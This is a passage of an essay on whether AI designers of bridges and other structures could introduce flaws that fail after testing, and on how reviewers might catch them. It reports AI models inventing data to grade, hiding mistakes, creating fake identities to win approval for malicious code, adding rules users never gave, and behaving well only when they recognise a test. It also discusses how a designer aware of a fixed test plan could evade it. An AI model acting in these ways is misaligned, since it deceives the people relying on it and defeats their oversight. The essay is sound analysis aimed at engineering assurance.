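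| Small model after training | 80 | 96 |

The trained model's best rocket landed within 12 metres of the target, but the model needed about 3,000 simulated flights to surpass the human, who had only ten attempts. The comparison shows that training works well when simulations are easy to run, but it is a poor measure of which is the better engineer.

The score gave little weight to strength. In the altitude task, the stress check was worth 10 points and low cost was worth 15, so by the published formula a rocket could break up and still score up to 90. A rocket that barely held together got the same 10 points as one with a generous margin. This rewards a model for thinning the walls to save money until the check only just passes, much as Thompson's optimiser removes spare strength. The check covered a single flight, and the score did not measure how many flights the rocket would last.

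### The EngDesign benchmark

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader benchmark, EngDesign, with 101 tasks in nine fields, including control systems, computer chips and structures. Specialised software or a custom script tests each design against its requirements. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time. The highest pass rate was 50% in structural design and 29% in mechanical systems, and no model passed any task in analogue circuit design.

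Models did much better when Guo and colleagues gave them the scores and error logs from earlier attempts, and o3 passed almost 60% of a subset of 71 tasks after ten rounds. The feedback came from the same program that decided whether the design passed. A model can use it to correct a deflection that is too large, but will get no error message about a crack that the program does not calculate. None of the three main measures (pass rate, average score and consistency across repeated attempts) included service life.

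Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. A higher score would still give no information about service life unless the scorer measured it. An engineer could add a fatigue calculation to either benchmark to test whether a model can design for a known failure mechanism, but this wouldn't test whether the model would notice a mechanism that the task omitted.

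Software can quickly generate thousands of shapes that meet the visible requirements, but some of them violate hidden ones such as fatigue life. Grosser calls this a "verification gap". His paper draws mainly on a year of interviews and does not measure how often this happens. The same gap occurred without AI when the load rating of the collapsed Interstate 35W bridge left out the gusset plates.

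### Whether rarer errors are harder to find

In March 2026 the American Society of Civil Engineers published an account of how engineering firms use AI. In it, Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at Walter P Moore, said his firm had tried a model on the American licensing exam for professional engineers. The model scored about 70%, roughly what he would expect of a graduate engineer. He argued that if models are eventually right 98% of the time, the remaining errors will be harder to find and correct.

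Reynolds is probably right about each individual error. But a reviewer who stays alert when every third calculation contains a mistake may start to trust the calculations when mistakes turn up in only one in fifty. The remaining mistakes are also likely to be the plausible ones. Guo and colleagues found that most failures in EngDesign came from lack of engineering knowledge and violated requirements, and that arithmetic errors were rare. A reviewer can find an arithmetic error by repeating the sum, but can find a missing load only by thinking of it independently.

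A better model can leave fewer errors in the finished design, even if nobody reviews its work. Suppose a model does 1,000 calculations and gets 30% wrong. A reviewer who finds 90% of the errors leaves 30. A model that gets 2% wrong makes only 20 errors before any review. The number can still rise if firms respond to better models by producing far more designs and checking each less carefully. With 10,000 calculations, a 2% error rate and a reviewer who finds half of the errors, 100 remain.

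Showing that a model has become this reliable also takes work. By the formula for tests without failures, a firm would need 114 correct results in a row to be 90% confident that the error rate is below 2%. The test tasks must resemble the work the model will do, and someone must know the right answers, but there is no answer key for a new bridge.

According to ASCE, firms may also have AI systems check each other's work. This will help most if the systems make different mistakes. Two checkers that each miss a tenth of errors will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent. But two models trained on similar textbooks may overlook the same load. If many firms use the same model, one mistake could appear in many structures, as a design defect does across a fleet of satellites.

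### Who signs the design

American engineers have to stamp their drawings and declare that they are in "responsible charge" of the design. The stamp belongs to a licensed person, so using AI does not transfer this responsibility to the software. Whoever signs is answerable for details that other people or software produced, as was the firm that certified the plans for the Interstate 35W bridge.

The rule identifies a responsible person but does not guarantee that this person understands the design. Alastair MacGregor of the engineering firm WSP told ASCE that engineers need time to digest what AI produces before they can feel that a solution is theirs. But clients who know that AI saves time already ask architects for lower fees and faster delivery, and the easiest way for a firm to meet these demands is to shorten the review.

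Grosser proposes that firms keep the exact version of the model, the prompts and requirements they gave it, and the results of standard tests. Decades later, an investigator could use these records to see whether an engineer had left out a load or the model had ignored it. Nobody can now establish the origin of the error in this way for the thin plates in Minneapolis. The records would be less conclusive if the AI had introduced a flaw deliberately. Even for an unintended error, they are useful only if the firm also keeps the model in working order, perhaps long after a statute of repose has ended its liability.

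## Could a delayed flaw by a capable AI designer be caught?

A capable AI designer might be able to produce a structure that passes every test and fails years later. The argument for this has four premises, and an honest mistake satisfies three of them. An AI system that planted a flaw on purpose could also leave a plausible reason for it in the records that Grosser wants firms to keep.

| Premise | Does it also hold for an honest mistake? |
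|---|---|
| Engineers accept a design on the evidence of a finite set of tests | Yes |
| A designer who understands the physics better than the reviewers can foresee failures that lie beyond those tests | No, because a mistake requires no foresight |
| Training and selection reward what people measure before the evaluation horizon | Yes; human firms also win work on price and speed |
| A failure after the horizon comes too late to correct the designs already built | Yes |

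The Comet and the Interstate 35W bridge met all the conditions except foresight, and nobody wanted either to fail. Most of the argument therefore also applies to accidental flaws, which engineers already have to deal with.

Even together, the premises show only that an AI designer would have the opportunity to introduce a delayed flaw, not that it would have a motive. Training that rewards only what people measure before acceptance neither discourages nor encourages flaws that appear later, so a deliberate one would need some other cause.

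Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, describe several possible causes of a flawed AI design. The system may make an error. It may be misaligned, pursuing the design objectives in a way people did not intend, perhaps because a requirement seemed too obvious to write down. Or someone may manipulate it, for example by corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in its input. They add that the system could itself be the source of harm, for instance by concealing ways a product can fail. They call their analysis theoretical, and it concerns highly autonomous AI designers, which they consider a more distant prospect than today's tools.

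Misalignment, unlike concealment, doesn't require an AI designer to have identified the flaw. For example, a system that leaves no room for an inspector's camera may have done what the engineer asked but not what the engineer wanted.

### Where trial and correction fails

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that AI is most dangerous where this cycle fails. The paper is mainly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but several of its examples are about products.

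Leaded petrol is the closest example to a dormant defect. It made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people took a long time to appear. A laboratory test could not have shown the harm, because it would have had to run for decades on a large scale.

In another example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The generator works as promised, and the plans spread around the world. But nobody asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and the AI had no reason to mention it. More testing of the generator as a power source would not have revealed this risk.

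Asking the AI what to worry about may not help either. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder. One AI warns him that a strange powder will explode, and another says it is for a harmless ceremony, but he knows too little to judge which is right.

An engineer reviewing a bridge is usually better placed than the lord. If an AI warns that a particular joint will crack, the engineer can calculate the stress or test a copy of the joint, and either may be much easier than finding the weakness without help. An assurance that nothing else will crack is harder to check, because the engineer would have to examine everything else.

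Wentworth also describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks training AI on human approval similarly fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see. Heute's *OpenAI-KI zerstört eigene Testumgebung* reports that an OpenAI model was supposed to grade some chats but did not have the files, so it invented seven complete conversations and graded those.

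In engineering, the cycle often works late and after serious harm. This is the weakness in Wentworth's argument, which mostly treats the cycle as either working or failing. The Comet investigation came too late for the 56 people on the two lost aircraft, but it changed how manufacturers tested later airliners. A delayed flaw is most dangerous if the first failure does irreversible damage, or if thousands of copies are already in use when it occurs.

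### Testing the designer and testing the design

Reviewers could try testing the AI itself by giving it sample projects, checking its designs for deliberate flaws, and trusting it if they find none. Many AI safety researchers doubt that a good result would mean much. A capable system may behave well because it is safe or because it recognises the test. It may also behave differently once people depend on it and can no longer easily correct it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did something similar with much simpler software, which recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

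A steel beam cannot recognise a test, so under the right load and environment it will bend or crack as it would in service, whatever its designer intended. Tests of a physical product are therefore better evidence than tests of its designer's behaviour, unless the product contains software.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how engineers build things that must work the first time. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote it after spending about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues worked on such projects. According to Byrnes, the engineers know exactly what a device must do and in which environment. They predict its performance by modeling the properties of its components, and they design tests to produce large amounts of data instead of just a pass or a fail. A measurement that disagrees with the model may reveal something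 nobody had thought of. Byrnes's colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe that worked on the first attempt, although nobody could test it beforehand in the Sun's outer atmosphere, where the probe flies.

Byrnes argues that these methods transfer badly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. Nobody can write a specification for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, because it is valuable for doing things nobody has thought of. Byrnes still considers these methods the bare minimum for a system that must work the first time.

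One reader objected that engineers could still make AI very reliable at narrower tasks. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Engineers would need to understand the car deeply to predict its behaviour outside the conditions they tested.

This is more encouraging for AI-designed bridges than for AGI. Byrnes's example of something whose purpose engineers can specify is a bridge, which must not fall down or sway too much under a given load and wind. Reviewers who understand the bridge well enough do not have to understand the AI that designed it. Göpfert and colleagues make the same argument under the name "explainable design". But reviewers can wrongly believe they understand a design, as engineers did with Orion's heat shield.

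### Physics is indifferent to intent

A crack grows at the same rate whether the designer overlooked a sharp corner or chose it, so a life test, a recalculation or an inspection can expose the flaw even if nobody knows whether it was deliberate. In a table based on their own judgement, Göpfert and colleagues credit both testing and explainable design with reducing errors, misalignment and manipulation.

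A flaw also does the same harm whether or not it was intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own objectives. DeepMind argued that such harm would require stealth at the level of the best humans. The reviewers answered that one accepted change can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither case involved concealment. Improving checks to prevent accidents like these will also make sabotage harder.

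But the same check may be less effective against a deliberate flaw. Honest mistakes are made without regard to the test plan, so a broad set of tests will catch some of them by chance. A designer who knows the plan could deliberately choose a flaw that none of its tests would detect.

Suppose there are 20 plausible load cases (combinations of load and environment), reviewers can test only five, and a flaw would show up in four of the 20. If the reviewers choose five at random after the designer has finished, they have a 72% chance of testing at least one of those four. If they always test the same five, a designer who knows them could make the flaw show up only in the other 15, and the chance falls to zero.

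Random choice is especially useful against a designer who plants flaws repeatedly. If each flaw shows up in only one of the 20 cases, the reviewers have a 25% chance of finding it. If they choose cases independently for each of ten flawed designs, they have a 94% chance of finding at least one flaw, which would give them a reason to re-examine the other nine designs. Random choice doesn't help if a flaw shows up only in a load case that is missing from the list of 20.

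Physical tests can therefore address this worry only if reviewers keep some of them unpredictable and keep control of the requirements. Göpfert and colleagues argue that different systems or people should set the task, produce the design and validate it. The AI that generates a design should not check it or alter the requirements, because it could then make an invalid design pass.

### How accurately a designer would have to predict failure

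Engineers cannot predict failure precisely enough to plant a flaw that fails on a chosen date, because fatigue lives vary too widely, even between nearly identical parts. The designer would also have to predict what other people will do during construction and use. At Champlain Towers South, the builders put the steel in the wrong place. The designers of the Interstate 35W bridge could not have known in 1965 where a contractor would leave a pile of sand in 2007.

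Scatter also gives the owners of a large fleet an early warning. Suppose a manufacturer builds *r* units a year, and the life of each follows a Weibull distribution with scale η and shape β. While failures are still rare, the expected number reaches one after about

$$t_1 = \left(\frac{(\beta+1)\,\eta^{\beta}}{r}\right)^{1/(\beta+1)}$$

years. With 100 units a year, a scale of 30 years and a shape of 3, this takes 5.7 years, and the manufacturer has built about 570 units by then. If the failures are much more closely timed, with a shape of 10, it takes 18 years, and about 1,800 units are in use. A precisely timed flaw would therefore be more dangerous, but also much harder to achieve. The owner of a single bridge gets no warning from a fleet in either case.

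A designer who only wanted a flaw to outlast acceptance would need less precision than one who wanted a failure on a set date. Ground tests usually cover only a small part of a satellite's mission, so the failure could come at any time in a long period afterward. The difficulty of predicting when a part will fail is therefore a strong objection to the idea of a scheduled failure, but a weaker one to the idea of a failure some time after delivery.

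It is also uncertain whether any AI designer has the necessary foresight. Yadav (2026), in *How AI-Driven Design Tools Are Missing the Mechanical Reality of Robotics*, argues that motion, variation between parts and manufacturing still expose the limits of these tools. *Fabrication Engineering*, a blog post from September 2026, describes programs that turn a written request into a solid model of a part, which can have sharp inner corners that concentrate stress under repeated loads. The post also cites an MIT study in which only 26% of objects restyled by AI remained structurally sound. When the researchers added a strength calculation, all 30 test objects passed.

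These flaws look like incompetence, but text-to-shape programs are a poor guide to what the most capable AI systems know about materials, and those systems are improving quickly. The evidence therefore does not show that AI designers will keep understanding less than their reviewers.

The difficulty of predicting failure gives reviewers little advantage over a saboteur, because they have to consider every way a structure could fail, while the saboteur has to foresee only one. The giant radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020. According to the summary of the National Academies' *Failure Analysis of the Arecibo Observatory 305-Meter Telescope Collapse*, "unprecedented modes of failure can never be fully anticipated" in such custom-designed facilities.

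### Asking for a simpler design

Reviewers can refuse a design they cannot understand. They can require ordinary beams, standard joints and materials with a long record, and ask for a reason for anything unusual. A designer who knows more than the reviewers then has fewer places where that knowledge is an advantage. Flaws also become easier to recognise, whether deliberate or accidental.

Engineers already distrust some computer-generated designs because they look strange. Winn, in *New AI 'copilot' lets engineers guide structural designs as algorithms create them*, reports that this is one reason topology optimisation is less common for buildings and bridges than for cars and aircraft. Some of the results are also impractical, with eight or more beams meeting at one point. Researchers at MIT developed a method that lets the designer intervene while the computer is still working. It highlights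 regions a person would probably want to change, and the designer can ask for thicker or thinner members there.

According to Infobae's *El MIT desarrolló un copiloto algorítmico para diseñar estructuras más fáciles* (2026), the designer's involvement improved ease of manufacture and resistance to buckling by 39% and added only 15 seconds to the design time. A simpler design may therefore lose less performance than engineers fear. However, the researchers trained the system on synthetic examples of probable human feedback and did not test whether people could spot a hidden flaw.

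Göpfert and colleagues also suggest that a design should have no feature that does not serve its objective, since such a feature may have a harmful secondary function. They favour designs close to the optimum, because requiring optimality leaves fewer acceptable designs in which to hide a flaw. This conflicts with Thompson's warning that optimising removes spare strength. A bar that looks useless may be a second load path. A better rule would ask the designer to explain every feature and accept "in case another part breaks" as an explanation, provided that someone checks it.

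A familiar appearance can also mislead reviewers. The gusset plates in Minneapolis were an ordinary type of part and did not look too thin. Simplicity helps by making a design easier to calculate, but reviewers still have to do the calculation.

### No confirmed physical case by December 2026

No public evidence up to December 2026 shows that an AI system deliberately planted a delayed flaw in a physical design. The nearest documented cases involve software. In August 2026, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported that AI had created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The following month, *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had hidden mistakes and broken rules. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in April 2026 that human and AI auditors often missed flaws planted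 in research code.

A dispute over Anthropic's Claude models in late 2026 shows how hard it is to establish intent even when the evidence is only hours old. Several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially AI research. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, said it had secretly added rules that overrode his customers' preferences about skin colour, and he published parts of his working conversations with it. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anything. The company blamed excessive caution and said that during long tasks the model sometimes keeps applying rules it has invented.

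Anthropic admitted that it had limited answers to certain AI research tasks during the first two days of its Fable 5 model, and called this a mistake. Realtid's *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera* reports that the company also deliberately reduced Fable 5.2's ability to do research that could speed up AI development. Anthropic distinguishes this from secretly damaging a user's project.

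Galić, in *Umjetna inteligencija razvila prirodnu pakost*, claims that independent measurements confirm a drop in performance when Claude works on competing AI systems, but does not identify them. Even a confirmed drop would not prove sabotage, because a deliberate limit on the model's abilities could have the same effect. Some users also cited Claude's apologies as evidence, but Drew Breunig, the founder of another company, noted that a chatbot may apologise even when its original decision was justified.

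If Anthropic's explanation is right, some of these cases were misalignment as Göpfert and colleagues use the term, because the model followed rules its users had not given it, without aiming to make their projects fail. It is unclear from the dispute whether that explanation covers every complaint.

The lack of known physical cases is weak evidence that none exist. If an AI system had planted a flaw in 2024 that took ten years to cause a failure, the failure would not occur until 2034. AI systems have designed few long-lived structures so far, so they have probably had few opportunities to plant such flaws, but we can infer little from this about how a more capable designer would behave.

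### Comparing the safeguards

Engineers can protect themselves against an AI designer without first deciding whether it is malicious. Each of the following safeguards can catch some flaws, whether deliberate or accidental, and past failures show what each may miss.

| Safeguard | What it catches best | Case that shows its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Load cases that other people choose after the design is final | Flaws outside a predictable test plan | Tacoma Narrows: the usual theory treated wind as a steady load |
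| Independent recalculation | Missing strength | Interstate 35W: several load ratings left out the gusset plates |
| Life tests and teardown | Damage that accumulates with use | Comet: earlier overloads had made the test cabin more durable |
| Proven design families | Problems caused by novelty | Bay Bridge: the rods used as a precedent had never been under high tension |
| Dissimilar backups | A flaw confined to one design or supplier | Citicorp Center: a storm could have strained the joints and cut the damper's power |
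| Staged use with monitoring | Failures in the first units, before many more are in use | Apollo 13: milder vibration on earlier flights had reassured NASA |
| Kept design records | The origin of a flaw, and other designs that share it | SPI: staff had falsified the test results |

Setting load cases and redoing the calculations are the cheapest of these, because reviewers can do both before anyone builds anything. Their value depends on how independent the reviewers are. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that outside reviewers do their own analysis of how harm could occur and then compare it with the developer's. A reviewer who starts from the designer's list of dangers is likely to miss whatever the designer left out.

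The same applies if the reviewer is an AI. A telecommunications engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) argued that AI-generated code and the AI-generated controls on it should come from separate systems, for the same reason that developers should not test their own software. Separate systems may still miss the same flaws, so a human engineer who calculates the main loads by hand, without seeing the AI's results, would be a useful third check.

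Life tests take longer, but they can be much more informative if they end with a teardown, in which engineers take the unit apart and measure the damage even if it has not failed. In the earlier example, a fatigue crack starts at 1 mm and becomes critical at 25 mm. After a tenth of the cycles needed to reach that size, the crack is about 1.18 mm deep. The part would pass a test of that length, but an engineer who measured the crack before and after could see that it was growing and estimate the part's remaining life. Byrnes describes this kind of data-rich test. The engineer still has to look in the right place, and the method is little help against a load that has not yet occurred.

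There is commercial pressure to shorten such tests. 404 Media quotes the nuclear official Rian Bahran, who expects AI to "substantially reduce the time and cost required to qualify advanced materials" for new reactors. Finding a promising alloy faster is a clear benefit, but shortening its qualification is safe only if the model that replaces the missing years of testing includes the mechanism that will eventually damage the metal.

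Proven designs and dissimilar backups can protect a system even if reviewers miss the flaw. Using a proven design restricts what the designer can change, while a dissimilar backup limits the damage if a flaw gets through. Both protections are easy to overestimate. A facility as unusual as the Arecibo telescope has few useful precedents. A backup must differ from the main system in whatever might contain the flaw. Landsat 8's backup electronics developed the same kind of fault as the originals within months. If one AI model designed both systems, they might look quite different and still share a mistaken assumption, so it is safer to have a different designer produce the backup.

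Staged use moves the evaluation horizon later, because an owner can install a few units, watch them and order more only if they remain sound. With the scale of 30 years and shape of 3 used above, 20 early units would have an expected total of one failure after about 11 years. Few manufacturers would wait that long. Using the early units twice as heavily would bring them to the same number of cycles in half the time, but it would not speed up corrosion in the same way.

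An engineer in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* said that assurance methods lag two to four steps behind deployment. He recommended planning how to collect evidence over the next four or five software releases instead of verifying a single release once. The idea is useful for physical products too, although replacing a bridge is much harder than releasing new software. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly recommends asking how long a safety argument stays valid and why. A bridge's safety argument should expire early if the bridge gets a new deck or its traffic changes.

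Design records, by contrast, usually become useful only after something has gone wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studies the records of AI systems that carried out tasks of 20 to 200 steps. People marked the first mistake in each failed run. The paper reports that the most frequent errors are not the ones that cause the final failure, so an investigator who counts the errors in a record may blame the wrong one. These mistakes arose naturally, and the investigators knew which runs had failed, so finding a concealed flaw in the records of a bridge that is still standing would probably be harder.

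Keeping the model and the request may not be enough either. *Fabrication Engineering* describes a comparison in which the same request, given twice to the same program, produced noticeably different shapes. The files contained no tolerances, materials or history of how the program had built the shape. A firm therefore has to keep the design it used, the intermediate versions and the results of every check, preferably in an archive that neither the designer nor the AI can alter.

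Such an archive would be most useful if one model had worked on many structures. Goddard's engineers connected the failing capacitors on different spacecraft partly because one of them happened to remember a conversation. If owners knew which model had designed which parts, they could inspect related designs as soon as the first part failed.
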